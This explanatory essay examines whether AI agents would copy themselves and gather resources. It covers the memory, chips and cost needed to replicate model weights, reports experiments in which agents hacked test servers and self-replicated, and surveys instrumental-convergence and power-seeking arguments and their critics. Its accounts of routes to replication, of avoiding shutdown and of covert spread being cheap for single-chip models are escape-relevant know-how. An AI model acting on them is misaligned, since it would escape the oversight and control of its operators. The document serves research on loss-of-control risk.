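# Why AI systems might or might not copy themselves and gather resources, and what limits their growth

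## What an AI system needs in order to copy itself

An AI agent self-replicates when it makes a working copy of itself that can do the same without human help. An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight, for instance by writing files, acting on the web or handing work to other agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) define an agent in roughly these terms.

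Most interest in self-copying comes from research on loss of control, a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. An agent that has spread to many machines keeps running when somebody switches one of them off. Under the European Union's Code of Practice, developers of general-purpose AI are expected to assess and reduce four systemic risks, and loss of control is among them, as *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes.

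Whether agents would copy themselves is linked to whether they would gather resources, because every copy uses resources and a working copy may be able to obtain more. Resources here are whatever an agent needs to run and act: chips, memory, electricity, money, access rights and bandwidth (the amount of data that can move per second, between a chip and its memory or between machines).

### The parts of a working agent

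The core of an agent is a model, which is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model produces useful output. They are stored in ordinary files, and anyone who has the files and suitable hardware can run the model. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight models.

A model's weights do nothing until a program runs them. Running a trained model, so that it takes an input and computes an output, is called inference. It normally requires an inference server, a program that loads the weights into the memory of one or more chips, waits for requests and sends back the model's answers. Setting one up is not hard. vLLM is a widely used inference server, and its *Qwen3.6 27B*, a set of instructions for serving an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Qwen, gives a single command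 with a handful of options to start the server.

A language model outputs text, so to copy files or rent servers it needs a harness, the program around it that gives it tools, memory and instructions and so makes it an agent. *SIA* (2026), a paper on agents that improve themselves, uses "harness" and "scaffold" interchangeably to mean all the fixed code and fixed text in an agent: the instructions at the start of every request, the code that detects when the model has asked for a tool and runs it, and the code that extracts the final answer from the response. For example, if the model writes a command to list the files in a folder, the harness runs the command and puts the result into the model's next input, and the cycle repeats.

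An instance is one running session of a model. Many instances can share one set of weights on one machine, because the server loads the weights once and uses them to answer many requests at the same time. People would ordinarily call these instances copies, but the word "copy" is better reserved for a second working deployment of the same weights and harness on other hardware, because such a deployment differs from an instance in almost everything that affects control and cost.

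### Memory, power and money

A copy therefore needs the files for the weights and the harness, a machine with enough memory, a running server, electricity, and someone or something that pays for it all. Memory is usually the requirement that decides which machines will do, and the arithmetic is simple:

size of the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A model with 27 billion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 54 gigabytes (GB) of memory. The data-centre chips that AI companies have bought in large numbers, such as NVIDIA's A100 and H100, come with 80 GB, so the model fits on one chip with 26 GB to spare. The server needs spare memory to store intermediate results for everything the model has read and written so far in a text. This cache grows with the length of the text and the number of instances running.

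The hardware advice for Qwen3.6-27B, a real model of exactly this size, shows how much the cache matters. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) ran the model on a single 80 GB chip. vLLM lists one chip for it at 1 byte per parameter but two chips at 2 bytes. The second chip is probably there to make room for the cache, since the model accepts inputs of up to 262,144 tokens (pieces of words), though the instructions don't say so. One chip can therefore hold the weights and handle a moderate amount of work, but it may not be enough for the same model under full load.

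| Model | Parameters | Bytes per parameter | Size of weights | 80 GB chips to hold the weights alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 2 | 54 GB | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 1 | 27 GB | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, mostly at half a byte | 27 billion | about 0.8 on average | about 22 GB | 1 |
| A model of a trillion parameters | 1 trillion | 2 | 2,000 GB | 25 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | about 0.56 on average | 1,560 GB | 20 |

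Developers can shrink a model by rounding its weights to fewer digits, a technique known as quantization. According to NVIDIA's card for a compressed Qwen3.6-27B on Hugging Face, a site where many developers publish model files, going from 16 bits per parameter to 4 makes the model about 2.5 times smaller. The reduction is less than fourfold because only some of the model's components are compressed.

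No single chip in common use can hold a model with a trillion parameters. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is a file of about 1.56 terabytes (1,560 GB) even after compression. The chip maker AMD (2026) ran it on eight of its MI355X chips, each holding about 195 GB of weights. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) used 32 of the more common 80 GB chips. Twenty could have held the file, but the server has to split the model equally among the chips, and the number of chips must divide both 96 and 7,168, two dimensions of the model's internal layout. Sixteen chips would satisfy that rule but could not hold the file, and the next number that satisfies it is 32.

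Once a model spans several machines, those machines must constantly exchange data. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a deployment of an earlier trillion-parameter Kimi model across 128 chips and identifies communication between machines as one of the main sources of delay. The deployment used that many chips to serve many users cheaply, though the model would run on far fewer. An agent copying a model of this size needs a cluster with fast internal links, and separate machines connected over the internet would be a poor substitute.

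Someone also has to pay for the chips. Hyperstack, which rents out chips and so has an interest in making the job look easy, quotes $64 an hour for 32 chips at the "spot" rate, a discount for capacity that the provider may take back. At that rate, one deployment of Kimi K3 costs about $1,500 a day. A 27-billion-parameter model on one chip would cost $48 a day at the same $2 per chip per hour. The payer could be the agent's owner, a customer, or the agent itself if it controls an account. It could also be a victim whose servers the agent breaks into, as Air and colleagues' agents did with test servers.

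Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, argues from these costs that covert spread of a current large model would be easy to detect, and adds that better hardware and algorithms may change this. The argument is convincing for a model that fills 32 chips but much weaker for one that fits on a single chip, since renting one chip for $48 a day is an ordinary purchase.

### Three things that people call copying

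**Adding instances** is the simplest way for an AI system to copy itself. The system sends more requests to a server that already has the weights in memory, and more sessions run on the same hardware. Agents routinely do this when they hand subtasks to other agents. No files move, and stopping the server stops every instance on it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) mentions a similar method, in-place scaling, which an agent can use to keep a service available without spreading to other machines. The document uses "self-replication" only for cases where an agent sets up a complete working replica on other machines, with weights, application code and runtime environment, without human supervision.

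That definition describes **moving the weights** to new hardware, which is the only one of the three that produces a copy in the strict sense. In Air and colleagues' breakdown, the agent has to transfer the prompts, weights and harness, then get the server on the new machine to answer requests.

Whether an agent can copy itself depends first on where its weights are stored. Hintze notes that a language model cannot normally read its own weights, because they determine its output but are not part of its input. But if an agent's harness lets it run commands on the machine that stores the weights, it can copy the weight file like any other file. Copying is even easier for an agent that runs on an open-weight model, because it can download the same weights from a public site without access to the file it is running on.

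Other agents reach their model through a company's API (application programming interface). The harness may run on a customer's laptop, but it only sends text to the company's servers and receives text back, so the weights never leave the company. Air and colleagues write that "API models cannot transfer their own weights", and in their tests they gave such models the weights of an open-weight model to install instead. An API agent could copy its harness and access key to a second machine, which might look like replication from outside. But both harnesses would still depend on the company's servers, and the company could cut both off by cancelling the key. To get the weights, the agent would have to break into the company's systems or already have some legitimate access inside them.

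A file copy is also exact. Hintze compares copying with other ways a language model might reproduce, such as training a new model on the old one's output. In a test with one of the smallest pre-trained models, this training took billions of tokens and days of computing time, and passed on only part of the old model's knowledge. Copying the file takes almost no computing time by comparison and loses nothing. Because exact copies do not vary, they do not evolve by natural selection, which requires inherited variation.

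**Passing on the role** moves even less. Someone, or the agent itself, gives the prompt and the stored memory to another model, which continues the same tasks under the same name. In *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, Zhao and Zhao (2026) define a lasting agent by what moves in this case: its identity record, its memory, and its own code, prompts and tools. They treat the model, the harness that calls it and the machine as replaceable. They moved an established agent to another host and from one company's model and harness to another's, and its identity record, memory and task numbers survived. They claim only this mechanical continuity and expressly do not claim that the agent behaves the same afterwards.

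Zhao and Zhao also distinguish migrating an agent, which means halting it in one place and resuming it in another, from replicating it, which means running the same saved state in two places at once. If somebody copies the agent's folder to two servers, both copies have the same identifier, and nothing in the files shows which one is the real continuation. Their software has a rule that only one of the two may act, but the rule binds only copies that cooperate, so it doesn't stop a detached copy that has its own working passwords.

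*Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) begins to measure how much of an agent survives such a handover. Two small open-weight models, one from Meta's Llama family and one from Qwen, each turned 48 invented histories into memory. Each model was then tested on how well it could answer questions from the other's memory compared with its own. With prose notes, accuracy rose by 9.91 percentage points in one direction and fell by 13.28 in the other. With facts in a fixed format of subject, relation and value, it hardly changed. About 80 percent of the errors with notes came from facts that the writing model had lost when it made the notes, which a new reader cannot recover. Both models had under 10 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about large models. Still, they are a reason to doubt that an agent's behavior would predict that of a successor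 with the same notes.

This route is nonetheless open to agents that cannot reach their own weights. All it takes is some text and access to a model.

### Three questions and five positions

An AI system that is able to copy itself will not necessarily do so. A capability is what a system can do when it is told to try, and a propensity is what it tends to do when it has a choice. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in AI agents, holds that loss of control requires both, and lists autonomous replication among the capabilities and power-seeking among the propensities. A system may have the capability without the propensity, so that it copies itself competently when instructed but never otherwise. It may also have the propensity without the capability, so that it tries to copy itself but fails because it has no access to its weights.

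If a system had both the tendency and the ability to copy itself, its growth would still depend on how far the copying could go and how much more the copies would get done. An agent might make one copy and then run out of chips it can access, or it might make a thousand copies that together accomplish little more than ten would.

People often mistake evidence on one of these questions for evidence on another. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* finds the material on capabilities and propensities "scattered and unevenly evaluated", and notes that many tests produce performance figures without showing how they relate to loss of control.

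Researchers who write about the subject hold roughly five positions. Some argue that agents with very different final goals would nearly all have reason to gather resources and run more copies of themselves, a claim known as instrumental convergence. Critics reply that AI systems could have such a reason without tending to act on it, and need not seek either resources or copies. A third group argues that systems that happen to get copied become more common, whatever their goals. On growth, some argue that serial work (steps that must come one after another) and the work of coordination limit how much extra copies can add. Others accept these limits but maintain that very large growth is still possible.

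## The argument that almost any goal favours more resources and more copies

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would find many of the same means useful. Even an agent whose goal was to count grains of sand would be helped by more computing power, money and time. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) called tendencies to seek such means "drives", and expected them in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design unless somebody explicitly counteracted them. Later writers developed the idea into a philosophical thesis and then into mathematics. Some of their results show that an agent would have a reason to gather resources, and others establish how many possible goals would favour doing so. Neither kind of result yet predicts how an existing system will behave.

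### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro's example is a robot whose only goal is to win games of chess. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), an edited transcript of a conference talk about the paper, begins by defining an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. The argument applies whether engineers build the system from neural networks or theorem provers.

Omohundro then argues that such a system would make itself more consistent. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis would travel in circles, burning fuel without ever becoming better off by its own standards, and a rival could exploit it. According to a theorem from economics, an agent avoids every loss of this sort only if it behaves as though it gave each outcome a number, called its utility, and chose the action with the highest expected utility (the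 average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). Competition in markets and in nature removes only the weaknesses that some rival already exploits. A system that could inspect and rewrite its own program would have reason to remove the others too, so he expects advanced systems to come close to the economist's ideal of a rational agent.

A chess robot of this kind compares actions by how many games they are likely to win. If somebody unplugs it, it wins none, so actions that keep it running score higher. More computing power would help it choose better moves. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) adds that money would pay for chess books and tutors. The robot could get both computing power and money by breaking into computers and robbing banks, and a goal that mentions only chess gives it no reason not to. It would also do better to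 acquire resources early, so that it could use them for longer and keep others from getting them first.

According to this argument, any system that chooses its actions by their predicted effect on a goal has a reason to gather resources and copy itself. A particular system may not choose this way, and a goal that also gave weight to other people's safety or property would change the calculation. Omohundro accepts this and proposes building systems with cooperative goals and constraining them with laws and enforcement, much as societies do with people.

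### Bostrom's thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) called this claim the "instrumental convergence thesis". He pairs it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal (one that an agent has for its own sake, not as a step towards something else). If that is right, an observer can infer almost nothing about a system's goals from the fact that it is highly intelligent. One of the few things the observer could predict is that the system would pursue the means that nearly all goals share.

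The convergence thesis combines two claims. The first is that certain things, such as resources, would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of goals and situations. The second, which Bostrom presents as an implication of the first, is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. Like the philosopher Gallow, Thorstad (2026) separates the two claims in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* and argues that the second is harder to establish.

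Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that people have good reason to file their tax returns, but nobody would call that a drive. His argument also doesn't rely on Omohundro's claim that advanced systems would remove all their inconsistencies. An agent that doesn't expect anyone to exploit its inconsistent beliefs loses little by keeping some of them, and it saves effort. The argument that agents would seek resources still holds, because an agent needs only rough foresight, not perfect consistency, to see that more computing power would help.

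Bostrom argues that a superintelligence with no serious rivals would have reason to keep gathering resources even after it had enough to run on. With mature technology, it could turn matter and energy into almost anything that served its goal, including faster computation, backup systems and defences. Getting more resources would also become easier. One successful launch of a spacecraft that builds more spacecraft from the material it finds could open up much of the observable universe. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use resources from the rest of the cosmos to compute better plans for that planet and to guard it.

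He extends this to goals that look finite. Suppose an agent wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to check that there are 32 and that each meets the specification, and then check again. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but an agent that maximizes expected utility would continue as long as no other action had a higher expected utility.

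That condition limits the example a good deal. The agent must be able to keep checking without giving up anything it cares about, but present systems run on resources that cost money, and an agent that had to account for the rent on its chips would soon have a reason to stop. Bostrom says agents without the technology to acquire resources at little expense may often find that expansion isn't worthwhile. The same may hold for agents that compete with others of similar power, and he thinks strategic considerations among such agents could qualify the thesis in ways nobody yet fully understands. His argument for unlimited acquisition is therefore strongest for an agent very unlike any that exists. For other agents, it gives only a reason to acquire resources when doing so helps their goals more than it hinders them.

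The argument that almost any goal favours more resources and more copies has exceptions. *Basic AI drives*, an entry on the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate took place, describes two. One is an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. The other involves two AIs with the same goal, where the less capable one might destroy itself to let the other pursue it alone.

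### A model with regions, resources and actions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a mathematical model of an argument that had until then, they write, been purely philosophical. Their world consists of separate regions, each of which is in some state. At every time step the agent divides its resources among the regions and picks an action in each. The resources it assigns to a region determine which actions it can take there, and an action may use up resources, give them back or produce new ones. A resource can be energy or matter, but it can also be a technology, which the model treats as something that makes further actions possible. When the agent halts, it scores the final state of the world by adding up a value for each region:

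U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here s₁ is the final state of region 1, and U₁(s₁) is how much the agent values that state. The agent always carries out a plan with the highest possible total.

Critics of Omohundro had suggested that a powerful AI would leave humanity alone, since there is plenty of matter and energy elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares address this in their model by considering a region to which the agent is indifferent, meaning that nothing that happens there affects its score. They answer the critics with the idea of a "cheap lunch", a series of actions in a region that returns every resource it uses and produces something new. They compare it to making solar panels, which uses energy that the panels later replace.

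Suppose a cheap lunch exists in the region, and the agent can pay for it with resources that its best plan leaves idle. The first theorem shows that at least one best plan then takes resources from the region. This is only a permission, since another plan that leaves the region untouched may be equally good. If the new resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it possibly could without them, a second theorem gives a stronger result: every best plan takes resources from the region. A third theorem extends this to an agent that cares about the region to a limited degree. Every best plan still takes resources from it if

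value elsewhere with the region's resources > best value elsewhere without them + the most that the region's own state can matter

For example, suppose the agent can score 100 elsewhere without the region's resources and 130 with them. If the state of the region can change the agent's score by at most 20, every best plan takes the resources. If it can change the score by 40, the theorem doesn't apply, and protecting the region may be the better plan.

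The Bit Universe, a toy world in the same paper, illustrates the mechanism. Each region is a row of symbols, and each symbol is 0, 1 or X. The agent can "burn" a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1 or back. It wants as many 1s as possible, in some regions more than in others. Suppose there are two regions of four 0s each, and the agent cares only about the first. If it stays out of the second region, it has to burn two of its own symbols to turn the other two into 1s, and it scores 2. If it burns everything in the second region, it has enough energy to turn all four of its own symbols into 1s, and it scores 4. An agent that also cared about the second region would still change it, turning most of the symbols there into 1s and burning the others, whatever arrangement the region's inhabitants might have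 preferred.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that their theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. But the theorems set out the argument's conditions, so a critic has to say which one fails. Someone who expects a perfect maximizer to leave a region alone must hold that taking the resources there would use up more than it yields, that those resources would not help the agent elsewhere, or that the agent values the region enough to protect it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find the first implausible for Earth, because every square metre of land receives on the order of 10 million joules of sunlight a day. By the same reasoning, the agent in their model cooperates with others for as long as cooperation brings in more resources than force would.

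In the model, an agent that has a reason to do something does it, but only because it always finds the best plan, however hard the search. Benson-Tilsen and Soares liken this ability to near-omniscience. The agent is also outside the world it acts on, so the model can represent its survival and computing power only crudely. The model is no better at representing an agent that copies itself, so the case for copying has to come from elsewhere.

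### Why copies would help

An agent could have a reason to gather resources but not to spend them on copies. It might, for example, use all its chips to run one instance faster. The argument for copying therefore needs its own premises, and writers have offered four considerations in support of it.

**Insurance.** Having copies protects an agent from being wiped out by a single accident. If a machine has a 10 percent chance of failing each year, and failures are independent, the chance that three machines all fail in the same year is only 0.1 percent. Omohundro adds that damage is usually local, so an agent would gain most by spreading its copies over distant places. But distance alone doesn't make failures independent. An API agent gains very little protection from running harnesses in distant places if they all share one access key.

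Copies can work in parallel, for example by playing several games of chess at once. Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), a post on Omohundro's website, says that if a robot can play more chess by making copies of itself, it should try to make them. This is a strong reason to copy when a job divides into independent pieces, such as separate games, but a much weaker one when the goal is a single excellent game, in which each move depends on the one before.

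An agent with goals in distant places has a reason to put copies there, because signals take time to arrive. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to travel from Earth to Mars, depending on where the two planets are. An agent on Earth could not steer a vehicle around a rock on Mars in time, but a copy on Mars could. For Bostrom's self-replicating spacecraft, the delays would be years. This reason for copying is much weaker on Earth, where a signal in optical fibre takes only about a tenth of a second to reach the other side of the planet.

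An agent that needs help could hire a person or use a different model, but it would then have to work out what that helper would do when nobody was checking. An exact copy has the same weights and harness, so the agent has good reason to expect it to pursue the same goal in the same way. Omohundro writes that copies would usually still protect themselves, because each is surer of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's. However, the more an agent can trust its copies, the less it loses if somebody switches it off. Bostrom accepts this, arguing that software agents that can copy themselves exactly may have little reason to preserve any particular running version, as long as agents with the same goal carry on.

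Trust of this kind also depends on how the goal refers to the agent. If the goal is that good chess gets played, a copy's games count as much as the original's, but if the goal is "that I win", each copy has a different "I", and two perfect copies could end up playing against each other. The same condition appears in another text from Self-Aware Systems, where the robot may want to replicate "depending on how its values are encoded". Copying therefore depends on more conditions than resource gathering does. Copies must be able to serve the goal, and their help must be worth more than the hardware they occupy.

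### What share of possible goals favours keeping options open

Omohundro and Bostrom write of "almost all" goals but don't count them. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) offers a way to do so, using Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of an agent's choices. The world is in one of a finite number of states, and the agent's actions, sometimes combined with chance, determine which state comes next. A reward function represents the goal by assigning a number to each state. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and an optimal policy yields the highest total reward. In most of these models, rewards count for less the later they come. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much less, and values near 1 describe a patient agent.

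The paper defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure the power of a state, Turner and colleagues ask how well an agent starting there could do under each of many reward functions, and they take the average:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [best achievable total reward from s − reward of s itself]

The formula subtracts the reward of the starting state because the agent can't control where it starts. The factor in front converts a total over all future steps into an amount per step, so the figure doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

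A small example illustrates the measure and the theorem. An agent stands at a fork and cares only about where it ends up. The left path leads to a single end state, which the agent can never leave. The right path leads to a junction where the agent can choose among three such end states. Suppose the rewards of the four end states are drawn independently from the same distribution, with no ties. Each end state is then equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of the four are on the right, so going right is optimal three times in four. The right path is favoured because it leads to more end states, not because of anything in the agent's character.

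The two paths also differ in power. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the left end state is worth 1/2 on average. At the junction the agent can take the best of three draws, which averages 3/4. This 3/4 is an average reward, while the "three times in four" above is a share of cases. A different distribution would change the average but not the share.

Turner and colleagues start from any reward function and consider every way of rearranging its numbers among the states, so their theorem doesn't assume independent draws. Suppose the four rewards are 10, 6, 3 and 0. There are 24 ways to assign them to the four end states. The 10 falls on the left in 6 of these and on the right in 18, so the share on the right is again three quarters.

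The proof starts with any arrangement in which left is best and exchanges the reward on the left with the reward of one particular end state on the right, which makes right best. Every arrangement that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right, so arrangements that favour left cannot be in the majority. The swap works because the options on the right include a set that exactly matches the options on the left, which is the symmetry the theorem requires. When one set of lasting outcomes contains such a copy of another, and the remaining outcomes do not overlap with either, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the larger set as favour the smaller. The result holds for agents that maximize average reward over the long run.

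Shutdown is often a state with no way out, while an agent that keeps running can still reach many other states. In Pac-Man, moving into a ghost ends the game, and moving away leaves thousands of lasting outcomes open. The optimal policy therefore avoids the ghost for most rearrangements of any reward function, even though most of these have nothing to do with the game's real score.

The argument is weaker for gathering resources than for avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues prove that optimal policies tend to end up in larger sets of outcomes. From this they "conjecture" that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. The theorem applies to copying only if having a copy opens up more lasting outcomes than it closes off, and a copy that used up scarce money or chips could do the opposite. Nor is the action that leads to more power always more likely to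 be optimal. In one of their examples, one of two actions leads to a state with more power, 3/4 against 2/3, but is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, because the more powerful state is a detour for most reward functions.

The theorem gives a share of possible goals, counting every rearrangement of rewards among states equally. But developers try to specify useful goals, so some rearrangements are likelier than others, as Turner and colleagues point out. A share of three quarters would therefore mean a 75 percent chance that a given system would go right only if nothing were known about how people had chosen its goal. Turner and colleagues also say that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power, since real tasks are rarely fully observable and trained systems are rarely optimal.

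### From optimal agents to trained ones

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) replaced the requirement that the agent be optimal with a property they call retargetability. A decision procedure takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. It is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if every setting that makes it choose the first set can be rearranged into one that makes it choose the second.

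They also made the counting more precise. If each setting that leads to the smaller set has n distinct rearrangements that lead to the larger one, then at least n times as many settings lead to the larger set. At the fork, the left reward can trade places with any of the three on the right, so n is 3 and at least three quarters of settings lead right. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the same bound for a toy world from the paper by Turner and colleagues, where the earlier proof guaranteed only a half. It also suggests that perhaps one reward function in a million would favour dying at once in Pac-Man, though it offers this figure only as a possibility.

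The paper's examples show that the property is very general. A procedure that picks the outcome with the highest utility has it. So does one that works like the throw of a die, choosing death when its setting is 1 and survival when it is any number from 2 to 6. Picking an outcome at random also qualifies, since two of the three outcomes in the example involve staying alive. A procedure that chooses death whatever its setting does not qualify. The range of examples makes the theorem robust, but "tends to seek power" here means only that most settings lead to the larger set of outcomes. This can be true of a procedure that has no interest in survival, such as the die.

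To extend the argument to trained agents, Turner and Tadepalli treat the whole training process as the decision procedure. The setting is the reward function that the developers use, and the outcome is what the trained agent does. Their example is Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game that is notoriously hard for AI agents. The agent has five possible first moves, one of which is down. If a procedure takes the move with the highest immediate reward, at least four times as many reward functions favour one of the other four moves as favour down. Nobody can write out a real training process and check it this way, so applying the argument to it requires assuming that rearranging the rewards would redirect the trained agent's behaviour accordingly.

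Assuming that training is retargetable is weaker than assuming that the agent is optimal, and it does not require the trained agent to have the reward as its goal. Turner and Tadepalli stress that rewards shape a network during training but do not guarantee that it will pursue reward in new situations. The assumption still has to hold for the particular training process. A process that could teach an agent to stop when told, but could not teach it the rearranged alternatives, would not be retargetable in the required sense. Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable training methods to be more retargetable, because developers want systems they can direct to many tasks, but they label this part of the paper speculation.

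The proof also requires that the count include the rearranged settings. If developers would only ever use a narrow family of reward functions, the count has to stay within that family, which may exclude the rearrangements that produce the lopsided ratio. For example, a company that trains a coding assistant chooses among rewards for working code and helpful answers, rather than among all the ways of assigning numbers to states of the world.

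Thorstad lists a 2023 paper by Krakovna and Kramar among several that build on the model of Turner and colleagues. Applying the model to a particular trained system requires an assumption about which of the goals consistent with its training the system has acquired. It also requires a description of the system's options, because the model's ratio depends entirely on how many outcomes lie on each side of a choice. With both, researchers could turn the count of outcomes into a forecast and test it by experiment.

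## The argument that AI systems need not seek either

Critics of instrumental convergence mostly accept that money and chips would be useful to an AI system, but they doubt that anyone can predict from this what the system will do. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their aims, yet few people try to become one, because the attempt takes years and may well fail. Gallow uses this example in *Instrumental Divergence* to distinguish how useful something would be from whether it is worth pursuing, which also depends on the time and resources required, the chance of success and the alternatives.

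A common reply is that getting resources would have only small drawbacks for a very intelligent system. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the drawbacks small is already assuming something about the agent's desires. He is right about some drawbacks, such as having to break rules the agent dislikes breaking, but others also depend on the agent's ability. A system that can write a program in a minute gives up less by writing it than a system that needs a day, whatever else it would have done with the time.

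### How far an agent would have to go

Thorstad calls the two claims in Bostrom's thesis Goal Realization (certain things would help a wide range of agents) and Goal Pursuit (many agents would probably pursue them). He adds a third, much stronger claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that agents would pursue these things so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The argument that power-seeking AI threatens human survival depends on the catastrophic version, but many writers define instrumental convergence as Goal Realization and then assume or argue that Goal Pursuit follows. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* questions Goal Realization as well, arguing that the thesis needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

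Omohundro's chess robot would rob banks because its only goal concerns chess. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An agent with several goals may find power useful for most of them and still not seek it if doing so would harm the others.

This argument bears more on how much agents would take than on whether they would take anything. An agent that rented a few extra chips without permission would fit Goal Pursuit but come nowhere near causing a catastrophe. Thorstad points out that most people sometimes pursue money, far fewer do so in ways that greatly harm others, and hardly anyone seeks to rule the world.

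The usual informal case for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit starts from misalignment, meaning a system has goals people didn't intend or wouldn't want. Thorstad expects some misalignment. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. The catastrophic conclusion requires a system that gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or one that values something else so much that the harm hardly counts.

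Researchers have seen smaller failures. They rewarded one agent for minimizing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, and when keys became plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems, and that language models understand what people mean much better. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if it were a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It said it would not, and gave sensible moral reasons.

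One such answer is weak evidence, because it shows only that the model can recognize a monstrous plan when somebody describes it. It does not show what an agent would choose halfway through a long task in which the harm was less obvious. Thorstad argues only that the leading arguments fail to establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, not that it is false.

### Do the theorems fill the gap?

Thorstad also raises three objections to Turner and colleagues' theorem, which shows that most rearrangements of any reward function favour the larger set of outcomes.

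Thorstad objects that the theorem supports only the claim that an agent already pursuing humanity's disempowerment would resist being switched off, and gives no reason to expect such an agent. This reading is too narrow, because the theorem covers rearrangements of every reward function, including harmless ones. But Thorstad is right that the step from keeping options open to taking resources is only a conjecture. He adds, following Gallow, that disempowering people might close off options, since it could leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

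In his most inventive objection, developers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but can never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and the theorem then implies that entering Dreamland is usually best. This deduction is correct. At the earlier fork, with one end state on the left and three on the right, right was usually best. If the left path led instead to a choice of ten rooms for counting sheep, left would be best in ten arrangements out of thirteen.

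Defenders of the theorem could accept this, but then a simple trick would make most agents safe. They could also reply that no sophisticated agent would care which room it counted sheep in, so the ten rooms should count as one. The reply is plausible, but it replaces counting with a judgement about which differences matter to the agent, and someone would have to make the same judgement about the states on the right. The objection doesn't refute the proof, but it shows that the ratio depends on how finely the modeller divides up the world.

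Thorstad also argues that counting the possible rearrangements of an agent's rewards reveals little about that agent, because it maximizes the rewards it actually has. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If those values were swapped, he would rather rob her, and adding blackmail and murder to the list of options greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime. This does not make him more likely to commit a crime, because he could not easily have ended up with the swapped values.

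Turner and colleagues' model has no training process, and Turner and Tadepalli's extension to training is speculative, so neither can establish whether the rearranged goals were ever likely. Thorstad's objection therefore holds against anyone who uses the count of goals as a forecast. But neither his objection nor a comparison with a decent man's upbringing shows that training reliably produces the values developers want.

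### Random desires

Gallow asks what would follow if an agent's desires were random. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and gives every way the world could turn out a random number for how well it would satisfy Sia's desires. The numbers are independent, share the same average, and are as likely to fall a given distance above it as below. Sia then chooses whatever has the highest expected utility. Gallow assumes random desires for the sake of argument, and thinks it fair to object that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to have some arbitrary desire.

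For any two actions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. Biases appear only when it has three or more options or makes several choices in a row.

One bias is towards actions with predictable results. The expected utility of an action with a single certain result is one random number. If an action has two equally likely results, its expected utility is the average of two random numbers, which tends to lie closer to the middle. When desires follow a normal distribution, the spread of this average is 71 percent as wide as that of a single number. Predictable actions are therefore more likely to be the best option, and also more likely to be the worst. The effect can be small. In Gallow's illustration with three actions, Sia chooses them with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 percent, compared with 33 percent each if there were no bias. New technology or greater intelligence might make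 Sia's future less predictable, so this bias could count against seeking them.

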